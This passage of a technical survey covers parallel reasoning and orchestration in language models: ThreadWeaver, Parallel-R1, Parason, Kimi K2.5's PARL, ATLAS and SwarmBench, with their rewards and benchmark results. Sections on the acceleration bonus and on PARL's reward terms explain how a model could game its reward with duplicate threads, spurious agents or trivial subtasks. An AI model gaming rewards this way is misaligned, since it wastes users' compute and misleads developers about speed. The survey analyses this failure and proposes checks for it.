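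Even before RL, forking helped when APR had enough tokens. With 20,000 total tokens, APR solved 80.1% of puzzles, compared with 66.6% for a vote over seven single chains. With fewer than about 4,000 tokens, it did worse than a single chain because it used some of them to write instructions for its threads.

### ThreadWeaver's outlines and training examples

No search program can write unlimited examples for ordinary mathematics. Pre-trained models also reason well in a single chain already, so teaching them to fork can make them worse. *ThreadWeaver*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses both problems with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A fork takes three steps:

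1. The model opens a parallel block and writes an outline, with one numbered subtask for each thread.
2. A program outside the model starts a thread for each subtask. The thread sees everything written so far, including the whole outline, but none of the other threads' text.
3. When every thread has generated its end marker, the program adds their full text to the main chain, and the model continues.

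ThreadWeaver's threads have more context than APR's. Joining them keeps all of their text, so the main chain grows by the full length of every thread. A thread can't start threads of its own. ThreadWeaver runs on unmodified serving software because its program only has to request continuations of a text.

To make training examples, the researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 53,000 mathematics problems, took 1,000 of the correct solutions, and rewrote them with GPT-5:

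- GPT-5 marked the stretches of each solution that did not depend on one another, and a script turned those stretches into threads.
- It removed phrases such as "as before" where they referred to another thread.
- It wrote each outline entry using only the text before the fork, so that the outline would not give away a result.
- Automatic checks then discarded badly formed examples, which left 959.

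GPT-5 had the whole solution available when it chose where to split it, but a model still working on a problem does not. The researchers therefore added a round of self-training, in which the fine-tuned model attempted all 53,000 problems and was trained further on the 17,491 attempts that were correct and well formed. These attempts had fewer but longer threads, with an average of 4.0 parallel blocks per solution, down from 6.3, and 969 tokens per thread, up from 541.

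The table follows the model through training on AIME 2024.

| Stage | Accuracy | Attempts with well-formed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 76.0% | – |
| 959 rewritten examples | 74.5% | 56.4% |
| 959 rewritten examples, then RL | 77.9% | 41.9% |
| Self-training | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Self-training, then RL | 79.9% | 72.4% |

Imitation alone made the model less accurate than it was at the start. Self-training did not raise accuracy directly, but RL worked better after it. More than a quarter of the final model's attempts still contained a malformed block, often because the model ran out of tokens or stopped before closing it.

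### A reward for correct answers and shorter paths

In the RL stage, a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns

reward = 1 + min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − (longest path ÷ total tokens)

The acceleration ratio, η, is the share of all tokens that lie off the critical path. The bonus is 0.5 times this ratio, capped at 0.2 to keep it small compared with the point for a correct answer.

| Answer | Total tokens | Longest path | η | Reward |
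|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Correct | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Correct | 20,000 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0.4 | 0 |

The bonus stops growing once 40% of the tokens are off the critical path, so the model gains nothing by splitting its work further.

### One advantage for all threads

In GRPO, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same problem, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. When an attempt contains several threads, the method also has to determine how much credit each thread gets.

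ThreadWeaver's version, P-GRPO, gives every token in every thread the advantage of the whole attempt. This follows from the mathematics of the method. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its segments, each given the context that its thread could see, so

log P(attempt) = log P(segment 1 | context 1) + log P(segment 2 | context 2) + …

Training changes the model in the direction of the advantage times the gradient of this sum. The same advantage therefore multiplies every term.

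The credit each thread receives is correct on average but noisy. If one of three threads finds the answer and the other two repeat its work, training makes all three more likely. The useless threads become rarer only if attempts without them receive higher rewards over many problems. An auditor therefore can't treat the credit a thread received in training as evidence that it helped.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. P-GRPO omits this step because it can make a slight difference in the bonus count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, four with a reward of 1.1 and four with 1.2. The advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −1 and +1. A group with four correct attempts at 1.1 and four wrong ones at 0 also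 ends up with advantages of +1 and −1.

With the division, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 74.8%. Without it, accuracy was 79.9%.

### ThreadWeaver's results by benchmark

The table compares ThreadWeaver with a second copy of Qwen3-8B trained with the same RL set-up but no forks. The second copy produces a single chain, so its critical path and total are equal.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, single chain | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Tokens, single chain | Critical path, ThreadWeaver | Total tokens, ThreadWeaver | Speed-up |
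|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19,400 | 16,900 | 21,100 | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24,600 | 24,000 | 27,300 | 1.03 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13,800 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 1.16 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7,200 | 6,400 | 7,700 | 1.23 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10,600 | 7,300 | 8,400 | 1.53 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15,200 | 12,800 | 15,500 | 1.21 |
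| Average | 72.2% | 71.9% | 15,100 | 13,200 | 15,800 | 1.22 |

ThreadWeaver was slightly less accurate on five of the six benchmarks and slightly more accurate on the sixth, so its speed-up came with very little loss of accuracy. The speed-up column averages the ratio for each problem, which gives a short problem as much weight as a long one. The ratio of the average paths, 15,100 to 13,200, is 1.14, which is a better estimate for a builder who cares about total waiting time.

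The speed-up was smallest on AIME 2025, where solutions are longest. According to *ThreadWeaver*, the speed-up depends on how well a problem divides as well as on its length, and many Minerva problems contain separate calculations or checks. The critical path on Minerva was 3,300 tokens shorter than the single chain, but forking accounts for only 1,100 of those tokens, which moved into parallel threads. The other 2,200 were saved because ThreadWeaver generated fewer tokens in total.

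Measuring how much time parallel threads save requires a comparison with a separately trained single chain. Many papers instead divide a model's total tokens by the tokens on its own critical path, a ratio that measures how parallel the text is. On AIME 2025 that ratio is 1.18, but the user's wait shortens by a factor of only 1.03. The difference comes from tokens that a single chain wouldn't have needed, such as outlines and work that threads duplicate because they can't access each other's output.

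### Other ways to train the same skill

Four other systems show how much the training data, the reward and the aim can differ. The table adds APR and ThreadWeaver for comparison.

| System | Training examples | Reinforcement learning | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR | Searches written by a program | Rewards correct answers | More search in a small window |
| Multiverse | Solutions from a stronger model, rewritten with forks | None | Speed |
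| Parallel-R1 | Easy problems solved with forks by another model | Rewards correct answers and, in some phases, forks | Accuracy |
| Native Parallel Reasoner | The model's own parallel solutions | On parallel attempts | Speed and accuracy |
| ParaThinker | Several complete lines of reasoning per problem, with a merged answer | None | Accuracy |
| ThreadWeaver | The model's own solutions, rewritten, then its own parallel attempts | Rewards correct answers, with a bonus for acceleration | Speed at equal accuracy |

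Multiverse (Yang et al., 2025) converts existing chains of thought into parallel form and trains a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the results. In ParaThinker, all threads start at the question, so the model does not choose where to fork. It learns to keep the threads' reasoning varied and to merge them.

The source of the training examples appears to matter more than the strength of the model that wrote them. Multiverse's examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B. *ThreadWeaver* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 62.2% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on about 1,000 of them, compared with 74.5% after fine-tuning on ThreadWeaver's own 959 examples. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) similarly reports that examples the model generated itself beat Multiverse's by 10.1 points on average. Both papers compare their own data with a competitor's, but they reached the same conclusion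 independently. Examples in another model's style seem to disrupt reasoning that already works.

Learning the format lowered accuracy even when the examples suited the model. ThreadWeaver also fine-tuned two base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the 959 forked solutions or 1,000 ordinary ones. Training on the forked solutions led to lower accuracy on AIME 2024 than training on the ordinary ones, by 5.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. These figures come from the paper's table, although its text describes both gaps as roughly 5 points.

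*Parallel-R1* uses training data that takes less work to produce. It prompted an 8-billion-parameter model to solve problems in a parallel format. The model did so correctly on 83.7% of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but on none of the harder competition problems tested. *Parallel-R1* therefore taught the format on GSM8K and relied on RL to extend it to harder problems. After RL, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.4% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 32.4% after training on ThreadWeaver's 959 examples without RL, which suggests that RL did not make up for examples that were too easy.

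The researchers also compared an ordinary version, in which a thread can read the threads written before it, with an isolated version, in which it can't. A round of RL on GSM8K before the harder problems raised the ordinary version's average accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered the isolated version's by 8.6.

A successor, *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (October 2026), keeps the same training order. The model learns the format on GSM8K, then trains with RL on harder problems. The RL stage aims for threads that take different paths, which addresses a weakness of the earlier rewards, since none of them gives credit for a thread that adds something new.

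### How a model earns the bonus with useless threads

The acceleration bonus depends on the ratio of two token counts, so a model can increase it without producing the answer sooner. For example, a model that solves a problem in a single chain of 16,000 tokens earns a reward of 1.0. It could instead put the last 8,000 tokens in a thread and open a second thread that repeats the same work. The longest path is still 16,000 tokens, but the total is now 24,000, so η is one third and the reward is 1.17. A third identical thread brings the total to 32,000 and the reward to the maximum of 1.2, though the user waits just as long as for the single chain and the answer takes twice the compute. Solving the problem in one chain of 10,000 tokens would be faster but earn only 1.0.

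*ThreadWeaver* discusses this risk but reports no clear evidence that its model behaved this way. The paper attributes this to good training examples, the cap on the bonus, and a limit of 40,000 total tokens per attempt. But its test of the standard-deviation step points to the same problem, because that step gave the bonus more influence.

| AIME 2024 | Without the division | With the division |
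|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 74.8% |
| Total tokens | 21,100 | 30,100 |
| Critical path | 16,900 | 18,700 |
| Bonus implied by these averages | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With the division, the model received almost twice the bonus for a correct answer, but it was slower, less accurate and used more tokens. The extra tokens raised the ratio without shortening the path. The final model also sometimes wastes threads. In one example from the paper, which involved counting the zeros at the end of 42!, the model assigned the calculation to one thread and a check of the formula on smaller numbers to another, but according to the paper, each thread did both tasks.

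*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards forks even more directly. It distinguishes two kinds of thread. Each subtask thread produces something the answer requires, such as one of two distances in a geometry problem. Trial threads test different ideas, only some of which have to work. In the reasoning of nine models on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, trials made up 51% to 76% of the steps that could have run in parallel. For the commercial models, the researchers counted steps in published summaries because the full reasoning is hidden.

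The reward for a correct answer includes a bonus that grows with the share of tokens in subtask threads or in trial threads. Some runs apply a separate penalty that grows with the length of the critical path. The table gives averages for an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The second-to-last column divides total tokens by the length of the model's own critical path.

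| Training | Attempts that fork | Critical path | Total ÷ path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 14,100 | 1.27 | 78.3% |
| Large trial bonus | 98.8% | 15,700 | 1.71 | 80.4% |
| Large subtask bonus | 89.6% | 15,400 | 1.73 | 80.1% |
| Large trial bonus, path penalty | 95.3% | 14,500 | 1.72 | 80.3% |
| Large subtask bonus, path penalty | 96.5% | 14,300 | 1.74 | 78.0% |
| Small trial bonus, path penalty | 62.3% | 13,200 | 1.46 | 79.4% |

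With the large trial bonus, nearly every attempt forked, and the ratio that the paper calls acceleration rose from 1.27 to 1.71. But the critical path also grew by 1,600 tokens, and total tokens rose from about 18,000 to about 27,000. Users would have waited longer for a slightly better answer. Without the path penalty, every subtask bonus the paper tested made the critical path longer than imitation alone did, although the paper says that subtask rewards reduce waiting time.

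Unlike the bonus, the penalty shortened the path. In the last row, the path is 900 tokens shorter than after imitation, accuracy is 1.1 points higher, and the model forks less often than before. *ThreadWeaver* warns that a length penalty is hard to scale and can punish reasoning that needs to be long, which is a reason to keep the penalty small and check it on the hardest problems. A builder who wants faster answers should still reward a shorter path, since a reward for parallel text mainly produces more parallel text.

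Forks help when the critical path has a strict limit. When Zhang and colleagues limited the longest path to 2,048 tokens, the model trained with the large subtask bonus and no path penalty scored 34.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% after imitation alone. With a limit of 24,576 tokens, the advantage shrank to 5.5 points. The additional tokens that forks use are therefore easier to justify in a product that must respond quickly.

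A team that rewards forking can check for useless threads by measuring the critical path against that of a single-chain model, the total tokens, and the accuracy after deleting one thread's text before the join. If accuracy stays the same whichever thread the team deletes, the threads are probably repeating each other.

### Why models return to a single chain

Removing the bonus creates the opposite problem. After imitation training, 95.6% of the *Parallel-R1* model's answers contained a fork. The researchers then trained the isolated version with three different rewards.

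| Reward | Answers that fork | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Forking | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

The model almost stopped forking when training rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding forking directly kept the model forking but lowered its AMC 2023 score by 10 points. An alternating scheme uses the correctness reward for 80% of training steps. In the other 20%, a correct answer earns 1.2 if the model forked and 1.0 if it didn't, and a wrong answer earns −1. This scheme preserved most of the forking, but accuracy still fell on two of the four benchmarks.

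GRPO can train a model to fork less often because it compares attempts within a group. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a problem fork and two of those are correct, while three of the four single-chain attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.625. The forked attempts have an average advantage of −0.125 and the others +0.125, so training makes forks rarer, and the model then gets less practice at forking well. Because this reward ignores speed, training discourages a fork that halves the wait but slightly lowers accuracy.

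A recently fine-tuned model is probably in this position, because it has far more experience of reasoning in a single chain than of forking, and its threads can't correct each other before the join. ThreadWeaver reports a related effect. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 74.5% to 73.4% when ordinary solutions were mixed into the fine-tuning data, as Multiverse does. The paper suggests that these solutions may have strengthened the model's existing habit and slowed its adaptation to the new format.

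As training on correct answers went on, the *Parallel-R1* model placed its remaining forks later and later in the solution. Early on, it forked to look for an approach. Later, it tended to find an answer in a single chain first and then fork to check it. This carries less risk of spoiling a correct solution, but it saves no time because the forks come after the work they might have replaced.

APR had no bonus for forking either, yet its model opened more threads after RL. Each thread could hold only 4,096 tokens, so the model could search further only by opening more threads, and searching further solved more puzzles. Training on correct answers thus preserves forks that make answers more accurate, but the reward has to include speed to preserve forks that only make answers faster.

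A system can also go back to reasoning in a single chain without anyone noticing, because it still produces answers. *Native Parallel Reasoner* reports that earlier systems did so in more than 30% of test cases, while its own model reasoned in parallel in all of them. A rate of 100% shows that the model still reasons in parallel, but not that it forks at the right times, since some problems are faster in a single chain. Builders should compare how often their model forks on problems that divide well with how often it forks on problems that don't.

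### Does forking help more in training than in use?

*Parallel-R1* claims that forks may be most valuable during training, where they push the model to explore a wider range of solutions. The isolated version was trained for 200 steps with the alternating reward, then with a reward for correct answers alone. In the second phase the model forked less and less, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 kept rising and peaked at 25.6%. The paper reports this as a 42.9% relative improvement over ordinary GRPO, which implies a baseline of about 17.9%.

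If forks helped only when the model used them, accuracy should have fallen as they disappeared, so the result supports the claim, but only weakly. The difference of 7.7 points is about two problems out of 30, and the 25.6% is the highest point on a curve measured on the test problems. The forked model had also imitated solutions written by a stronger model before RL, whereas the baseline went straight to RL. Imitating those solutions alone raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 6.6% to 36.0% in the ordinary version and to 31.7% in the isolated one. A fair baseline would have imitated the same teacher's solutions without forks.

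Evidence from other systems is mixed, but most of it suggests that parallel threads help when the model is used rather than when it is trained. With APR, requesting ten threads raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.2% without additional training, and RL added almost nothing. ThreadWeaver tests the effect of training more directly, because it also ran the RL stage with single-chain attempts. Training with forked attempts gave 79.9% on AIME 2024 and training with single-chain attempts gave 78.4%, a difference of about half a problem. Across all six benchmarks, the fully trained ThreadWeaver was no more accurate than the model that had never forked, although better exploration during training should have made it more accurate.

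*Native Parallel Reasoner* reports clear gains over single-chain RL, but its model also forks on every test problem, so the gains could come from training with parallel threads, from running them at inference, or from both. *SPIRAL* (Goodman, 2026) reports benefits from training a model for the way it will later run, and benefits of that kind depend on running the threads at inference. Its model doesn't choose when to fork; it always samples a set of independent threads and then writes a final answer from them. Training rewards the threads for being useful together and the final answer for being correct. This gave up to 15% higher performance than GRPO when thread length, number of threads and merging were scaled up together.

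An experiment with two models could separate the effect of training with forks from the effect of forking at test time. A team would start both models from the same checkpoint, give them solutions from the same teacher and the same number of training tokens, and let only one of them fork during RL. It would then test each model with forks allowed and with forks forbidden, which is easy with a design like ThreadWeaver's because the model can also run as an ordinary single chain. If the model trained with forks still did better with forks forbidden, the advantage would come from training, and a developer could train a model with forks and then run it as a single chain.

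## Orchestrator models that direct many agents

An orchestrator assigns separate jobs to agents, whereas a model that forks its own reasoning opens threads inside one solution. An agent may search the web or run code for a hundred steps before it reports back. A step is one tool call or other interaction with the environment, and developers of these systems often count steps instead of tokens.

A builder can train the orchestrator for the job, or give a general-purpose model the necessary tools and a prompt.

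### Kimi K2.5: one trained model, many frozen ones

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Zhang's survey calls PARL the clearest public example of trained orchestration among the systems it covers.

The orchestrator has the usual tools for search, browsing and code, plus two for managing agents. One creates an agent with a name and standing instructions that define its role. The other gives a named agent a task and returns a single message when the agent finishes. The orchestrator can start several agents at once and reuse an agent later.

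In one of Moonshot's examples, a user supplies 32 videos with 24 hours of gameplay and asks for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator creates 32 agents, one per video, and each saves its analysis to a file. The orchestrator reads the files, then creates nine more agents to cut clips. In its reasoning, the orchestrator cites a file with instructions to use parallel agents for large videos, which weakens the example as evidence that it learned when to use them.

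During training, only the orchestrator's weights change. The agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at an earlier stage, and the training method treats their replies as information from the environment, like the text of a web page. Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing them:

- Credit is ambiguous. A correct final answer doesn't mean that every agent did its job, and a wrong one doesn't mean that they all failed.
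- Training the orchestrator and the agents together is unstable.

Moonshot also began with small agents and moved to larger ones later, which made training more efficient.

ThreadWeaver handles the same credit problem by giving every thread the advantage of the whole attempt, which is a noisy signal. K2.5 avoids that noise for the agents' work but not for the orchestrator's choices. If the orchestrator creates five agents and the answer is correct, the reward can't be used to tell which of the five were worth creating. Zhang calls this the non-identifiability of spawn decisions.

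Freezing may also specialize the orchestrator to the agents it trained with. The orchestrator learns how large a task those agents can manage, so it may divide the work too finely if a team later replaces them with stronger ones.

### The reward and the collapse into serial work

The PARL reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The main term, r_perf, scores the final result. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating agents, and r_finish rewards it when agents complete their subtasks. Moonshot reduces the weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

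The parallel term counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator reverts to doing everything with a single agent. Suppose that early in training, attempts that delegate succeed 40% of the time and single-agent attempts succeed 50%. If only success counted, training would make delegation rarer, as it did with forks in *Parallel-R1*. A bonus of 0.15 for delegating raises the average reward for those attempts to 0.55, above the single agent's 0.50, so training favors them. As the bonus shrinks, training keeps favoring delegation only if practice has raised its success rate above the single agent's.

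The bonus encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many agents without dividing the task usefully. The finishing term is meant to prevent this, but an orchestrator could still earn it by assigning trivial subtasks that always finish. Both incentives disappear once both weights have been reduced to zero.

Like ThreadWeaver, K2.5 doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, which could give a small bonus too much influence.

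Once the bonuses are gone, the training tasks have to keep the orchestrator delegating. Moonshot wrote tasks that one agent can hardly finish within its limits on steps and tool calls: searches across many independent sources, problems with several long branches of reasoning, analysis of long documents, and downloads of many files. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to use agents. APR's small context window also encouraged delegation. If a single agent can finish a task within the limits, none of the three terms rewards the orchestrator for finishing sooner.

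### Critical steps

Moonshot limits training and evaluation by critical steps, a version of the critical path that counts steps instead of tokens. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and any agents it starts then run in parallel until the slowest has finished. The definition is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running agent)

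The following run has two stages.

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Agents' steps | Critical steps | Steps in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10, 14 and 9 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 35 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 and 20 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 29 |
| Total | 3 | 61 | 37 | 64 |

Shortening the work of the agent with 20 steps would save the most time. If the orchestrator splits that agent's task between two agents with 10 steps each, the second stage falls to 11 critical steps and the run to 27, while the total stays at 64 steps. Adding a fourth agent with 12 steps to the first stage instead would raise the total to 76 and leave the critical steps at 37.

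Adding a useless agent can't improve this measure, whereas adding a useless thread raises the acceleration ratio in ThreadWeaver's bonus. But the measure doesn't count the extra compute the agent uses. In Moonshot's tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each agent at most 100. An orchestrator that started ten agents at each of 14 steps could use 14,000 agent steps without exceeding those limits. A builder who pays for compute therefore needs a separate cap on the total.

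Critical steps also measure waiting time imperfectly, because one step may be a quick search and another may be a long stretch of reasoning followed by code that runs slowly.

### What the swarm gained

The table gives Moonshot's scores in percent. WideSearch requires an agent to collect many facts from the web. Its score combines how many of the required items the agent found with how many of the items it returned were correct. Moonshot developed Swarm Bench itself.

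| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that discards old context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Moonshot presents the swarm's BrowseComp result as a gain of 17.8 points over a single agent, which failed automatically whenever its work outgrew its context window of 256,000 tokens. When Moonshot let the single agent delete its history at a set length and continue, it scored 74.9%. This simple method of managing context accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points, and the swarm adds the other 3.5. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management too, since each agent works in its own window and returns only what the orchestrator needs. It also reports that the swarm took far fewer critical steps than the agent that deleted its history.

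The 16.7-point gain on Swarm Bench is less informative about ordinary work, because Moonshot designed the tasks to reward parallel division.

The speed results are stronger. On WideSearch, Moonshot measured how long a single agent and the swarm each took to reach a given score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 units, and the swarm's grew from 0.6 to 1.6. The swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest advantage at the highest target. The technical report gives this range for execution time, but Moonshot's current product page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, gives it as a reduction in critical steps.

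The main comparison has no swarm with an untrained orchestrator, so it can't separate the benefit of having agents from the benefit of PARL.

### ATLAS: an orchestrator without special training

Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, let a general-purpose model decide how many attempts a problem deserves. At each turn the orchestrator reads all the candidate solutions so far and chooses one of two actions:

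- Explore sends the original problem to a fresh solver, which sees none of the earlier attempts. The solver returns an answer, its reasoning, a description of its approach and its confidence.
- Stop ends the process, and the orchestrator writes the final answer from what it has read.

The prompt gives the orchestrator principles instead of thresholds: one candidate is not enough evidence, agreement is the strongest evidence when solvers used different methods, repeated failure suggests that the problem is too hard for the solver, and each further attempt must justify the compute it uses. The orchestrator can therefore consider why two solvers agree, which a vote-counting rule cannot. However, this approach provides no statistical guarantee about when the orchestrator stops.

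The orchestrator and solver were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the system made at most eight attempts per problem. In Self-Refine, the main competitor, the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. The version in the table doesn't stop early. Scores are in percent.

| Method | HLE-Verified | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
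| Majority vote | – | – | 83.3 | 23.2 |
| Self-Refine, no early stop | 58.0 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 21.1 |
| ATLAS | 56.0 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 23.7 |
| ATLAS with a choice of solvers | 60.0 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 24.0 |

ATLAS improved on a single attempt on every benchmark, but Self-Refine beat it on HLE-Verified, a set of checked questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and matched it on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. ATLAS's advantage is that it called the model far less often than the fixed methods did. On GPQA Diamond, it made an average of 2.14 attempts per question and answered five more of the 198 questions correctly than a single attempt did. The version in the last row can also call other models, so its higher scores don't come from better allocation alone.

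Qin and colleagues kept Sonnet as the solver and found that stronger orchestrators raised accuracy and lowered cost. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 82.8% with the smaller Haiku as orchestrator, 85.9% with Sonnet and 86.9% with the larger Opus. A single Sonnet attempt scores 83.3%, slightly better than several attempts orchestrated by Haiku. The cost per question was $0.36 with Haiku, $0.35 with Sonnet and $0.29 with Opus.

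Qin and colleagues attribute part of the gain to having one model both gather the evidence and write the answer. When they used a separate model call to write the final answer from the candidates, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on LiveCodeBench, rose by one point on HLE-Verified and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks. These results hardly support the explanation, but they show that the extra call isn't worth making.

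Like Adaptive-Consistency, ATLAS has a long critical path because it runs its attempts one after another. The first two solvers could start together, since the prompt always requires at least two candidates.

### SwarmBench and the value of running more at once

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, compared ten models as orchestrators. The benchmark has 400 problems in eight tasks, which test three skills:

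- Dividing work: downloading a set of files, answering questions about two dozen or more documents, and solving hard competition mathematics.
- Delegating it: reviewing a research paper from several angles, tracing a system failure through logs and other records, and a treasure hunt on an unknown map that requires two kinds of agent.
- Merging the results: writing a long survey article and filling in a table from web searches.

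The orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or solve the task itself, and part of the task is hidden from it. It chooses a model for each agent from a pool that is the same for every orchestrator. The table gives selected scores, and its last row is for Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone.

| Orchestrator | Average | File download | Paper review | Failure tracing | Treasure hunt | Web table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
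| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 81.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 75.5 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 55.9 | 78.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 29.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 78.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 76.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 23.8 | 40.1 | 65.4 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

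On SwarmBench, GPT-5.4 led on six of the eight tasks. Kimi K2.5, the only model tested with published training as an orchestrator, ranked ninth of ten on average, although it came second on failure tracing and on the treasure hunt. It had been trained to direct copies of itself using its own tools, but in SwarmBench it had to direct other agents without those tools. Orchestration training may therefore not carry over to a different set-up, so builders have reason to test it there first.

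Haiku scored higher as an orchestrator than alone on six tasks and lower on file downloads and failure tracing. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration, because Haiku can assign work to other models when it orchestrates. Gao and colleagues tested models working alone only if they were in the agent pool, so the scores rank the stronger models as orchestrators but don't show whether GPT-5.4 does better by directing agents than by doing the work itself.

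Gao and colleagues measured the average number of agents each orchestrator ran at once and its parallelism gain, the time the run would have taken in series divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but its gain was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain while running a moderate number of agents.

One explanation is Amdahl's law, under which the work that must run in series limits the speedup. If an orchestrator runs eight agents for 10 minutes each and spends 20 minutes planning and merging, the job takes 100 minutes in series and 30 in parallel, a speedup of 3.3 times. If another runs five agents for 10 minutes each and spends only 3 minutes on its own work, the time falls from 53 minutes to 13, a speedup of 4.1 times with three fewer agents. Gao and colleagues also point to agents that wait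 for one another or repeat work.

The gain, like the ratio of total tokens to critical path, compares a run with a serial version of itself, so repeated work can raise it. The time one competent agent would need is a better baseline.

Extra spending had a similarly uneven effect. Scores generally rose with cost in mathematics and file downloads, but on five of the other tasks some cheap runs did nearly as well as the best. A language model judge rated the orchestrators lowest at merging results. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons from past runs and added them to the orchestrator's context, which consistently improved results on several tasks without any training.

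### Choosing where to search next

An orchestrator can also be useful when a task doesn't divide into parts. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) addresses open-ended problems, such as making a program faster, where any solution might still be improved. A single coding agent tends to settle on one approach early and then spend hours on small edits.

In their system, every agent works on its own version of the program. The orchestrator reads summaries of all the attempts and decides which version each new agent should start from. Some agents begin with a fresh context, so that earlier ideas don't influence them, and others inherit the conversation of the agent whose work they continue. Virk and colleagues found that ideas stayed more varied when the orchestrator could not prescribe them. They also report that agents with a shared memory tend to abandon their own approaches once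 they see that another agent is ahead.

Virk and colleagues tested allocation directly with a simplified form of the system. They tried five fixed arrangements of 60 attempts, from 5 agents with 12 rounds each to 30 agents with 2. The orchestrator also had 60 attempts and could decide only which version each attempt started from. Averaged over three runs, it beat the best fixed arrangement on four of five tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because a builder wouldn't know in advance which fixed arrangement was best.

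The orchestrator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents were the weaker MiniMax-M2.5, which had struggled as an orchestrator. The test supports putting a strong model in charge of cheaper ones, but it does not show whether a model can direct copies of itself equally well. The count of 60 also excludes the orchestrator's own reasoning.

### What developers disclose about deployed systems

Moonshot has raised the limits on its agent swarm since K2.5. Its product site, Kimi, listed a maximum of 100 agents and 1,500 steps for that model. The current page lists a maximum of 300 agents and 4,000 steps for K3 Swarm, the same figures that Zhang records for K2.6. These limits come from Moonshot itself, and the number of agents used for a typical task can't be inferred from them.

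For K2.6, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* repeats the main features of PARL: frozen agents, a trained orchestrator, and rewards for the result, for parallel work and for completed subtasks. It defines serial collapse slightly differently, as handing everything to one agent. It is a product page, and the K2.5 report remains the source for the formula and test conditions.

Other developers disclose less about allocation.

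| System | What the developer has described | How allocation is decided |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Tools, reward, frozen agents, step limits and results | Trained orchestrator |
| Codex and Claude Code | Parallel agents and, in Claude Code, agents that users define | Training for coordination undisclosed |
| Gemini Deep Think | Many ideas generated in parallel, then revised or combined | Number of threads and stopping rule undisclosed |
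| GPT-6 Pro | Parallel agents, added in October 2026 | No training method established by the release note |

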